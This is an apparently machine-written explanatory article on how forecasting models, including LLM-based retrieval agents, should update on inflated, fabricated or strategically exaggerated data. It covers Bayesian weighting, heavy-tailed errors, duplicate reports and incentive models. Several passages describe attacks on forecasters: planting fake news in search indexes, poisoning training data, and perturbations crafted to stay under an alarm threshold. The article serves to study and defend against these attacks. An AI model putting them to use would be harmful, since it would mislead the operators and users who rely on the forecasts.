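# How automated forecasting models respond to inflated or manipulated data

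## What an automated forecast is made from, and how its data can be false

An automated forecast is a computer program's estimate, based on data, of something nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the winner of an election. Power companies, hospitals and banks act on such estimates every day. The program cannot observe the world directly, so it depends on data that other people supply, and some of them have something to gain from supplying false data. A company may overstate its orders, or someone may publish a news story about an event that never happened.

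*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes every forecasting task in the same way. The forecaster receives a question and the information available before some cut-off, then returns a probability distribution for a later outcome, which can be a number or a yes or no. The information varies a great deal between tasks, and so do the opportunities to tamper with it.

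### Three kinds of forecaster

Until recently, forecasting usually meant fitting a model to one data set. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe how a researcher chooses a type of model, estimates its coefficients from the data, and estimates them again as new values come in. Their standard example is the vector autoregression, which forecasts each of several series as a weighted sum of the recent values of all of them. For three series, such as inflation, growth and an interest rate, with twelve months of history, the model needs 3 × 3 × 12 = 108 weights. Neural networks are fitted in the same way but have many more weights. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, trained one on a single customer's hourly electricity use. It forecasts the next 12 hours from the last 84 hours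 of readings, with an average error of 6.53%.

Developers train a pretrained time-series model once, on a large and mixed collection of series, and users can then get a forecast for a new series without refitting the model. Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai are well-known families of these models. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at Amazon that accepts up to 8,192 past values, along with related series and facts known in advance, such as holidays, and returns up to 1,024 future values. For each future step, it gives a set of quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 0.9 quantile, for instance, nine times in ten.

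Whether pretrained models beat fitted ones depends on the comparison. In results that Chen and Wang collected in July 2026 across 97 tasks, Chronos-2's error was 0.485 times that of a rule that repeats the last season's values, while the best listed baseline's was 0.816 times. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites other benchmarks in which pretrained models only match carefully tuned single-task models. But tuning takes time, and pretrained models don't need it. This makes them attractive for series that nobody has studied closely, and people are unlikely to notice bad data in those series.

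Neither kind of numerical model can make much use of news articles. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company estimating a property's value next year. If an article reported that a nearby building's foundation was shifting and the building was slowly tilting, anyone would lower the estimate, but that fact is hard to put into a table of past prices. A retrieval-based forecaster is a language-model system that searches for such documents and forecasts from what it finds.

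The system that Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater starts from a yes-or-no question. Ten agents (language models that choose their own next steps) each search for information, read the results, search again and settle on a probability. A supervising model compares their reasoning and runs more searches where they disagree. It then produces a revised probability, which replaces the average of the ten only if the supervising model reports high confidence. A final formula moves the result further from 0.5. Xu and colleagues see such systems as attractive because they can use news that changes the outlook before any effect appears in the numbers. This also exposes them to false news, since there are not yet any numbers to check it against.

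### Where false data gets in

False data can enter while a model is learning or while it is forecasting. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the training stage, when someone may control part of the training data, from the deployment stage, when someone alters the finished model's inputs. A bad input at forecast time leaves the model unchanged, but bad training data changes the model itself, so it can spoil later forecasts even when their inputs are accurate. That damage lasts until someone retrains the model.

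When a model is fitted to one data set, a false meter reading from this morning is an input today and becomes training data at the next refit. With a pretrained model, a customer who falsifies its own readings affects only the history that the model receives. To affect the model's weights, someone would have to insert false series into the developers' training data.

Retrieval-based forecasters are the most exposed to false data at forecast time. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, point out that the commercial search indexes these forecasters use include paid press-release wires and low-reputation outlets alongside major publishers, so anyone can publish into them. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for the training stage, but security researchers who study retrieval also use it for planting false documents where a model will find them.

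### How data can be false

Suppose a factory draws 500 kilowatts in a given hour, and a grid operator forecasts its load from its meter readings.

If the meter shows 497, then 504, then 499, missing the true value with no pattern, the error is random. Nobody has falsified the readings, and over many of them the errors roughly cancel. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TS-Fault* that robustness tests have mostly treated all bad data this way, although real faults have structure. A frozen sensor produces a disturbance with a beginning, a peak and a decay, and drift in one sensor can make others drift too, so these errors do not cancel.

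Inflation is a systematic overstatement, by an amount or a factor. For example, a meter inflated by a constant 10% shows 550 for 500 and 1,100 for 1,000. Whoever inflates the readings must control them but doesn't need to know anything about the forecaster. The harm depends on when the inflation began. If the readings had always run 10% high, fitting a model to predict true load from them would have set its weights to correct for the error. But if the inflation starts the day after fitting, the forecasts run high too. Using a pretrained model does not prevent this. Chronos-2 rescales each series by its own history, so a history multiplied throughout by 1.1 has the same shape after rescaling, and the forecast should come out 1.1 times as high.

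Selective exaggeration means overstating only the figures where doing so benefits the reporter. Suppose the operator rewards the factory for every kilowatt it uses below forecast. The factory then has a reason to report 550 kilowatts in the hours used to make the forecast and its true 500 in all the others. To do this, it must know which reports affect the forecast and whether raising or lowering them helps, and it must control those reports. Dividing every reading by 1.1 no longer corrects the data, because it makes the honest readings too low.

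Fabrication means inventing the record or the event, such as a news report that the factory will close in March when no such plan exists. It requires no access to a meter. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments with fake news, the falsifier knew only the forecasting question, controlled only what they published, and could not see the model or its searches. On its own, a language model cannot distinguish invented news from real news about events after its training ended.

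An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to move the model's output as far as possible. For example, the falsified readings might be 503 at two o'clock and 496 at three, with each change no larger than ordinary error but all of them arranged to push the forecast in one direction. Anand and Pappas write the falsified reading as the true value plus an attack signal, ỹ = y + a. They assume the attacker controls the incoming readings and knows the forecaster, the history it was trained on, and the alarm that watches for suspicious values, including its threshold. The attacker then looks for the signal that does the most damage without setting off the alarm more often than usual. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack with full knowledge white-box, one with little or no knowledge black-box, and anything in between gray-box. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit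 queries and see the answers. Full knowledge is a pessimistic assumption, but Anand and Pappas also construct effective attacks without any access to the forecaster.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast serves the same purpose even when its input is corrupted. Zhao and colleagues alter the history they feed to forecasters but still score them against the true future. That is surely the right rule, because the operator has to supply the power that the factory really draws.

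A point forecast is a single number, such as 500 kilowatts. A prediction interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome, such as 460 to 540 kilowatts with 80% probability. A model that outputs the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles gives an 80% interval. A probability forecast gives the probability of an event as a number between 0 and 1. Bias is the average amount by which forecasts are above or below the outcomes, so forecasts of 550 for loads that average 500 have a bias of +50. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of events with a forecast of 0.8 should occur.

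The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

- Forecast 0.8, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast 0.8, event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Answering 0.5 to every question gives a score of 0.25. On a benchmark of 498 questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1076 and the median forecast of a group of expert human forecasters scored 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant.

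A forecaster can ignore all its evidence, good and bad, and still pass a calibration test. If 30% of the factories in a region close within ten years, a forecaster that answers 0.3 for every factory is perfectly calibrated, even though it has ignored every report about them. Xu and colleagues therefore aim for sharp forecasts, meaning concentrated ones, subject to calibration.

### When a small update is a mistake

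A forecaster that receives doubtful data may adjust its forecast less than it otherwise would, widen its prediction interval, or decline to forecast at all. Any of these may be right or wrong, so the central question is whether the response fits the strength of the data as evidence.

Rational caution means moving a forecast less, or stating more uncertainty, to the extent that the data is unreliable. Corrupted updating means moving the forecast in a direction or by an amount that the data's evidential value doesn't warrant, which includes moving it too little. An interval from zero to the factory's maximum load will always contain the outcome, but it doesn't help anyone buying electricity. Declining to forecast can be sensible when the only meter has failed, but if last month's readings would have supported a decent estimate, it deprives users of that estimate and may be what a falsifier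 wants. Zhang and Stadie tried to make models decline to forecast by planting two articles that contradicted each other, but the models they tested still returned confident forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a factory closes this year at 10%, then receives a report that it is closing. Suppose also that the warranted forecast is now 90% if the report is the company's own legal filing, but only 20% if it comes from an unknown website. A forecaster that gives these two answers shows selective discounting, because it discounts unreliable reports while still responding to reliable ones. One that answers 20% in both cases shows blanket scepticism, which discounts true and false reports alike. Someone who tested only the website report could not tell the two forecasters apart, because both would move from 10% to 20%.

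Models also make small updates when nobody has falsified the data. Alur and colleagues found that language models pull their forecasts towards 0.5, often giving about 0.6 to an event with a true probability of 0.85. They suspect this comes from training on human ratings of the models' answers. Over many events that happen 85% of the time, a forecast of 0.6 has an average Brier score of 0.19, which is worse than the 0.1275 for a forecast of 0.85. When Alur and colleagues moved their system's averaged probabilities further from 0.5, its score on the 498 questions improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A cautious forecast from such a system may therefore result from this tendency rather than from the model discounting a source.

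The tendency is not universal. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a test by Nel on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were systematically overconfident. In *BayesBench* (2026), a set of controlled tests of belief updating, larger models could overshoot on a coin task, giving extreme answers when the correct answer was moderate.

Even the same model can change how much it updates its beliefs for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, updated by about the right amount early in a series of repeated games but too little later. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, in experiments, people judging an AI system also revised their beliefs in the right direction but only half as far as prescribed by Bayes' rule,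 the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Calculation errors explain less of this than they once did. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first, but that modern reasoning models compute the correct result exactly in test worlds that specify how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. A news story or a factory's own figures don't come with those likelihoods, so a person or some part of the system has to estimate how often that kind of source reports a closure that won't happen.

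## How far a forecast should move on a doubtful report

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a report counts as evidence, and so how far it should move a forecast. Suppose an electricity company expects demand of 100 megawatts tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 10. If the forecast's errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, demand will fall between 90 and 110 about two-thirds of the time. A regional distributor then reports that demand will be 140. The distributor's errors also have a standard deviation of 10, and are as often too high as too low.

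The best forecast lies somewhere between 100 and 140. The weight, the fraction of that gap by which the forecast moves, depends on the two variances (squared standard deviations):

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance) = 10² / (10² + 10²) = 1/2

forecast = 100 + 1/2 × (140 − 100) = 120

The company's own forecast and the report are equally reliable here, so the updated forecast is halfway between them. The report also makes the company more certain, since the variance falls from 100 to (1 − weight) × 100 = 50, a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the report's error had a standard deviation of 30, the weight on the report would be 100/1,000, or one tenth, and the updated forecast would be 104.

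Economists use the same formula for markets. *Price Adjustment to News with Uncertain Precision* (Hautsch, Hess and Müller, 2008) starts from a model in which traders know how precise an announcement is. Prices then move in proportion to the surprise, however large it is. That is reasonable only if traders do know the precision.

### Correcting for inflation

Suppose the distributor always adds 20 to its honest figure. The company should subtract 20 from the reported 140 to get 120, and forecast 110. The weight is still one half and the standard deviation still 7.1, because a known, constant overstatement removes no information. If the distributor instead multiplies its honest figure by 1.25, the company should divide 140 by 1.25 to get 112, and forecast 106.

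Usually nobody knows the inflation exactly. Suppose it averages 20 but varies from report to report with a standard deviation of 10. The company should still subtract 20, but what remains is less reliable, because the variation in the inflation adds to the ordinary error:

weight = 10² / (10² + 10² + 10²) = 1/3

forecast = 100 + 1/3 × (140 − 20 − 100) ≈ 106.7

The variance is now about 66.7 and the standard deviation 8.2, so the prediction interval should be wider than after a report with known inflation.

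Medical statisticians face this problem when they combine studies of uneven quality. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, reanalysed eight studies of a preventive treatment for Rhesus-negative pregnant women. They used expert opinion about each study's flaws to estimate a distribution for its bias, then corrected the studies' results and combined them. The correction almost tripled the variance of the combined estimate, but it also moved the estimate about 10% further from "no effect", making the treatment look more effective. A forecaster that only shrank every suspect number towards its prior would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

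### When the report may be an invention

Suppose next that the distributor doesn't inflate, but that only 80% of its reports are honest. The other 20% are inventions, equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 whatever the true demand. An honest report should move the forecast halfway, and an invented one should not move it at all. The company can't tell which it has received, so it should average the two answers:

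forecast = 100 + P(honest, given the report) × 1/2 × (report − 100)

The probability that a report is honest depends on the number reported. Honest reports vary around 100 with a variance of 200, half from demand itself and half from reporting error. An honest distributor would therefore rarely report a figure near 140, where the probability density is about 0.00052 per megawatt. The density for an invented report is 0.01 anywhere in its range. Multiplying these densities by the prior probabilities, 0.8 for honest and 0.2 for invented, gives 0.00041 and 0.002, so the probability that the report is honest is 0.00041 / 0.00241, or about 0.17. The forecast is 100 + 0.17 × 20, or about 103.4.

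| Report | Probability that it is honest | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.90 | 104.5 | 7.6 |
| 120 | 0.81 | 108.1 | 8.7 |
| 140 | 0.17 | 103.4 | 12.2 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 100.5 | 10.6 |

The report of 140 rightly moves the forecast less than the report of 120 does. The forecast peaks at about 108.8, for a report of around 125, and falls back towards 100 as reports rise further. Anyone who saw only the response to 140 might think the forecaster was ignoring its data.

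The report of 140 also makes the company less certain about demand, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 12.2. Either the report is false and demand is probably near 100, or it is honest and demand is probably near 120. The interval should therefore widen, even though the forecast has hardly moved.

Traders seem to reason in a similar way. In a 1996 model by Subramanyam, traders don't know how precise an announcement is and judge it partly by the size of the surprise. Prices then respond less per unit of surprise as the surprise grows, so a plot of price against surprise is S-shaped. Hautsch and colleagues, building on this model, found the same shape in the reactions of US Treasury bond futures to employment figures. They also found stronger reactions when past revisions suggested that a release was precise. The second finding matters because some huge surprises are true, and a forecaster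 that judged reports by the size of the surprise alone would miss them.

### Why normal errors never reject an outlier

Under the first formula, a report of 1,000 megawatts would move the forecast to 550, which is 45 standard deviations from both what the company expected and what the distributor reported. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review of fifty years of work, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) object that normal models produce a compromise even when it conflicts with every source of information.

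This happens because the normal curve falls so fast. An error of ten standard deviations has a density about 10⁻²² times that of no error, so almost any other explanation gets more weight. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, large errors are rare but plausible. Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a common choice, still has about 1/1,200 of its peak density at ten units of scale. If the report's error has such a distribution and the prior is normal, the most likely explanation of a report of 1,000 is that it is badly wrong, and the forecast returns towards 100. The honest-or-invented model produces the same effect by adding an explicit second component. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) lists both approaches among the classical Bayesian ways of handling contaminated data.

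Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the heavy-tailed approach to a 1961 suggestion by de Finetti, with formal theory following in the 1970s, including a 1979 paper by O'Hagan. As two sources of information move further apart, a suitable heavy-tailed model wholly or partly rejects one of them, generally the one with the heavier tails. Gagnon gives the prior heavy tails so that the model discounts it when it conflicts with data the analyst trusts. A forecasting model built that way would follow a false report more closely the more extreme it was, so the choice of which source gets the heavy tails matters a great deal.

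O'Hagan and Pericchi say that the proofs don't begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (2026) defines full robustness as reaching, in the limit, the same conclusions as if the outliers had never been in the data. It shows that in models of counts, an extreme input has different effects from an extreme value of the quantity being predicted, and that earlier theory covered only the latter.

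Heavy tails also make estimates less accurate when nothing is wrong with the data. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global–local shrinkage priors* (2026) reports an experiment on 120 observations with normal errors, in which a single entry was shifted by 0 to 30 standard deviations. The error in the normal model's coefficients rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while the heavy-tailed model's error stayed near 0.47. The heavy-tailed model was therefore much better with a gross outlier and somewhat worse without one. Robust filters for streams of readings face a similar trade-off.

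### Yes-or-no questions

For a yes-or-no question, the calculation is easiest in odds. A 10% chance that a factory will close is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose a source is right with probability r, whether or not the factory is closing. When it reports a closure, the logarithm of the odds changes as follows:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(r / (1 − r))

This is the same as multiplying the odds by r / (1 − r). A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9 and raises the forecast from 10% to 50%. One that is right 65% of the time raises it only to 17%. At 50%, the logarithm is zero and the forecast should not move. Below 50%, the shift is negative. If a source is right only 30% of the time, its report of a closure is evidence that the factory will stay open, and the forecast should fall from 10% to about 4.5%.

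A single accuracy figure can mislead, though. If one factory in ten closes, a website that never reports closures is right 90% of the time, but its silence gives no reason to change the forecast. The size of the change should depend on how much more often the report appears when the event is coming than when it isn't. If a website reports 60% of real closures and wrongly reports closures at 1% of the factories that stay open, its report of a closure multiplies the odds by 60 and should raise the forecast from 10% to 87%.

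A source's accuracy is usually uncertain. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact update for a source with a known record, assuming every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. After c correct reports and w incorrect ones, the source's next report multiplies the odds by (c + 1) / (w + 1). A record of eight right and one wrong gives a factor of 4.5, which moves the forecast from 10% to 33%. A source with no record gives a factor of 1, so the forecast does not change.

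This last answer assumes, debatably, that an unknown source is as likely to be worse than chance as better. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* assumes instead that a partly reliable source is always better than chance, in which case even an unknown website should move the forecast a little. Neither assumption suits every case, since most local newspapers are better than chance and a site set up to plant false stories may be worse.

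An improbable claim should also reduce trust in its source. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a rule by the philosopher Olsson that updates belief in the claim and trust in the source together. Suppose the forecaster expects a source to be right 80% of the time and gives that estimate the weight of ten past reports. When the source announces the closure, the forecast probability of a closure rises from 10% to 31%, and the source's expected accuracy drops to about 76%.

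### Why copies count once

If a second website reprints the first one's article word for word, the reprint would have appeared whether or not the factory was closing. It therefore multiplies the odds of a closure by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

Reports can also be partly dependent. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For normal errors of equal size, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reports. Suppose ten distributors all report demand of 140. If their errors are independent, the company should forecast 136.4. If the correlation is 0.3, the ten are worth 2.7 independent reports and the forecast should be 129.2. More reports of 140 with the same correlation could never raise it above about 130.8.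 If all ten are copies, the forecast should be 120, the same as with one report.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the yes-or-no version for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The last column applies their values to the factory.

| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Forecast, starting from 10% |
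|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 20% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 17% |

The common advice to count each source once is right only when the extra reports are true copies. Shao and colleagues gave language models three reports from each of two sources, along with a full description of how the reports arose. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answers unaided. When the reports were independent, telling these models to use only the first report from each source worsened their expected Brier score from about 0.133 to 0.177, the score a perfect forecaster would get if the extra reports had all been copies. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 had been counting three copies as nearly three separate reports, so the instruction improved its score by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but it worsened the score by the same amount when they were independent.

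*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The paper also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation, using false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets.

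Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report, but none when given three copies and a note that they all came from one wire story. Given the note, the three copies should count as one report, so acceptance should have been about 64%. The model accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so it was rejecting claims indiscriminately rather than detecting false ones.

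Training can reduce overcounting without this side effect. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on ordinary examples of belief updating, then gave them eight reports that only relayed evidence they already had. The models' log-odds drifted by about 1, enough to turn a forecast of 10% into 23%. A training method that penalised such drift cut it by about 90%, and the models still responded to new observations.

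Sometimes agreement itself is suspicious. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of line-ups have a hidden bias that makes 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees lowers it, because unanimity is then more likely in a biased line-up than in a fair one. Forty websites that announce the same closure, with no dissent or added detail, may deserve similar suspicion.

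### When the model of errors is wrong

These answers are all correct only if the forecaster has the right model of how reports go wrong. For the report of 140 from a distributor that is honest 80% of the time, the warranted forecast is 103.4 if invented figures range from 100 to 200. If they range from 100 to 1,000, an invented figure of 140 is less likely, and the warranted forecast is 113.0. If they all fall between 130 and 150, the warranted forecast is 100.8. If the distributor never invents figures, the warranted forecast is 120, and a forecast of 103.4 is too cautious.

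Data on rare large errors is scarce. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi note that researchers using earlier results in clinical trials may know a good deal about the centre and spread of a distribution but very little about its tails, which determine the conclusion when sources conflict. Similarly, a few dozen past reports from a distributor will show the usual error but may not include a single fabrication.

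A company that misjudges the inflation in a distributor's report can forecast less accurately than if it had ignored the report. Ignoring the report gives a mean squared error of 100. Correctly subtracting 20 and using a weight of one half reduces the error to 50. But the error rises to 150 if the company subtracts 20 after the distributor has stopped inflating, or if it trusts a report that is inflated by 20. The company can allow for uncertainty about the inflation by still subtracting 20 but lowering the weight to one third. The error is then about 56 if the inflation is exactly 20, and 100 if there is none, the same as ignoring the report.

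Bayesian updating can do worse than a crude rule if its reliability figures are uninformative. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares ways for an AI agent to store conflicting claims. When every claim had the same fixed reliability, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 and keeping the latest claim scored 73.5. When the reliabilities reflected how trustworthy each source was, Bayesian updating scored 100 and keeping the latest claim scored 74.3.

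A forecaster could try to learn those reliabilities from the reports themselves, but this may make things worse if it can't check outcomes independently. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) analyses a learner who judges testimony partly by how much it trusts the source, and judges the source partly by what it already believes. After repeated Bayesian updating, such a learner can end up finding credible only the views that support its existing, restricted evidence. A record of actual outcomes removes this circularity, provided the source keeps behaving as it did when the record was made. But a distributor that knew the honest-or-invented rule and wanted a high forecast would stop inventing numbers at random and report about 125 every time.

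## When sources exaggerate because a forecast depends on them

A distributor that reports 125 megawatts every day gives the company no information, because the report is the same whatever demand turns out to be. The company would soon ignore it, and the distributor would try something else. Economists call the point where this adjustment stops an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the source reports in the way that best serves its interests given how the forecaster interprets reports, and the forecaster interprets them correctly given how the source reports.

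### Vague reports and inflated ones

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what reports look like in equilibrium when lying carries no penalty. Suppose the distributor knows tomorrow's demand, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 megawatts. To be sure of its supply, it wants the company to forecast 10 megawatts too high. The company then can't rely on an exact figure from the distributor. If the company took reports at face value, the distributor would add 10. If the company subtracted 10, the distributor would add 20, and so on.

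A vague report can still be honest. Suppose the distributor reports only whether demand will be low (under 130) or high (over 130), and the company forecasts the middle of the range, 115 or 165. When demand will be 120, the distributor would like a forecast of 130. It truthfully reports "low", because 115 is closer to 130 than 165 is. When demand will be exactly 130, it would like a forecast of 140, which is 25 away from both 115 and 165, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the dividing line. These reports reduce the company's typical error from about 29 megawatts to about 18.

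With a bias of 10, no division into three or more ranges is stable. A bias of 2 would allow five ranges, and with a bias of 25 or more the company could learn nothing from the reports. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium reports always divide into ranges in this way, and that they carry more information the closer the two sides' interests are. A forecaster using a source with a bias of 10 should treat reports of 150 and 190 alike, even though this looks insensitive to the data.

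Real companies do publish exact figures, though, and often inflate them. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains this by dropping the assumption that everyone reads reports sceptically. Suppose many forecasters read the distributor's figure, a quarter of them believe it literally, and the distributor wants their average forecast to be 10 megawatts too high. It then adds 10 / 0.25 = 40 megawatts. The believers forecast 40 megawatts too high and everyone else correctly subtracts 40, so the average is 10 megawatts too high.

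If only 5% of readers believe the published figures, the distributor adds 200 to them. The figures therefore become less accurate as more readers grow sceptical, and a program that still takes them literally makes larger errors. Sceptical readers are unaffected because they subtract the full 200.

Penalties for lying also produce exact but inflated figures. In another example from Kartik and colleagues, the source's loss is the squared gap between the forecast it gets and the forecast it wants, plus k times the squared size of its lie. The inflation is zero at the lowest possible demand and rises towards the bias divided by k. With a bias of 10 and k = 1, the distributor adds about 5 megawatts when demand is 2 megawatts above its minimum, about 9 when it is 14 above, and never more than 10. Halving k doubles that limit. The company can still recover the true figure, but it has to know how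 the inflation varies with demand, since subtracting a constant would overcorrect the low reports.

These results hold only if the reported quantity has no upper limit. If the distributor's connection can carry at most 200 megawatts, it has no room to inflate its highest figures. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that sources with the highest true values then all send the highest possible report, however heavy the penalty. The company can't tell these sources apart, so it should widen its prediction interval for reports at the limit.

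### Why a forecaster should commit to a lower weight

So far the company has known what its source gains and loses by inflating the data. Usually these gains and losses differ between sources, and the forecaster can't see how. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that such a forecaster should deliberately give the data less weight than seems warranted.

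In the model, each source has a true value t, which the forecaster wants to estimate, and a gaming ability g, which reflects how easily or willingly the source inflates its report. The forecaster sees only the report x. It announces a weight b, and its forecast is b times x. We assume that t and g are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1, and we measure both as deviations from their averages.

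Every unit a source adds to its report raises the forecast by b, so inflation pays better when the weight is higher. If the cost of inflating rises with the square of the amount, the source does best to add b × g:

x = t + b·g

forecast = b·x = b·t + b²·g

mean squared error = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The term (1 − b)² is the error from responding too little to real differences between sources, and b⁴ is the error from gaming that gets into the forecast. Suppose the forecaster first collected data when nothing depended on the reports, so sources reported honestly. It would find that reports equal true values and set b to 1. Sources would then start gaming, and the mean squared error would rise to 1, the same as if the forecaster ignored every report.

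The forecaster would notice and refit. When sources respond to a weight of b, the best weight for the resulting data is 1 / (1 + b²), which is the Bayesian weight with b² as the error variance. After using a weight of 1, the forecaster would therefore choose 0.50. Sources would then exaggerate less, and the next refit would give 0.80, followed by 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65. The weights settle at about 0.68, the self-consistent weight, which refitting no longer changes.

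However, the mean squared error is lowest at a different weight, b ≈ 0.59, which solves 2b³ + b = 1.

| Weight used | Variance that gaming adds to reports | Mean squared error | Weight that then fits the data best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore reports) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best committed) | 0.35 | 0.289 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 (self-consistent) | 0.47 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (full trust) | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.50 |

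A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data the forecaster has, so lowering it slightly barely reduces accuracy. A lower weight also gives sources less incentive to exaggerate, which makes every report more informative. On balance, lowering the weight improves the forecast until the weight reaches 0.59.

This rule helps only if the forecaster commits to the lower weight and sources believe the commitment. Once the reports are in, the forecaster will be tempted to use a weight of 0.74 instead of 0.59, which would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258. But sources that expected the switch would inflate more, and the weight would end up back at 0.68, with an error of 0.318. A company that refits its model automatically every month breaks the commitment unintentionally, because each refit moves the weight back towards 0.68.

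In this forecaster's record, outcomes moved by 0.74 for every unit in the reports, while forecasts moved by only 0.59. The forecaster underreacted to each individual report, but its caution was rational as a rule for handling all reports, because a more responsive forecaster would have received worse data. A fair test has to compare whole rules, including the inflation that each one provokes.

This argument justifies lowering the weight only so far. When gaming ability and true value are unrelated, as here, the best committed weight is at least about 79% of the self-consistent one, however easy gaming becomes. A weight of 0.3 in this example would need some other justification.

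The forecaster must also be important enough for sources to react to it. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a bank in a market with many banks. If that bank alone underused credit data, borrowers would behave as before and the bank would make worse decisions than its competitors. A small forecaster should use whatever weight fits the data, so a weight of 0.59 would be a mistake.

The best weight also depends on who does the gaming. For instance, sellers of poor products may be the most likely to buy fake reviews, which narrows the gap between good and bad ratings. If such gaming is mild, the best weight can be above 1, because the forecaster has to widen the gap again, but it is still below the self-consistent weight. The conclusion can reverse if the forecaster also wants to predict gaming ability, as when a college values the skill of preparing for tests.

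Frankel and Kartik considered only rules in which the forecast is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the report, so they have not shown that a neural network should be made less sensitive to the report in the same way. They suggest that a forecaster with several kinds of data should reduce the weight most on the data that is easiest to manipulate. A lender would rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using this month. An electricity company could shift weight from a distributor's own estimates to readings from meters that the distributor doesn't control.

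### Inflated orders in a supply chain

Chipmakers buy production machines that take months to build, so they send suppliers forecasts of what they will order. These forecasts, known as soft orders, do not oblige the chipmaker to buy anything. A chipmaker that forecasts too few machines may lose production, but if it forecasts too many, the supplier bears the cost. This gives chipmakers a strong incentive to inflate their forecasts.

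Cohen, Ho and Terwiesch (2003), in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed 143 soft orders from a major chip manufacturer to one of its largest equipment suppliers. The buyer cancelled 43 of them (30%), changed the delivery date of 76, and bought the other 24 with the delivery date unchanged.

The supplier responded by largely ignoring the forecasts and starting work late. Cohen and colleagues used its starting times to calculate what costs would make that behaviour optimal. The supplier acted as if a cancellation cost about twice as much as a delay, and holding a finished machine cost about three times as much as a delay.

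The calculation assumed that the supplier was acting rationally, so the result can't prove that its caution was rational. An overcautious supplier would have produced the same starting times, and its excess caution would have appeared in the results as high costs. The 30% cancellation rate also reflects more than inflated forecasts, because demand for chips changes quickly and a buyer that forecast honestly would still have cancelled some orders.

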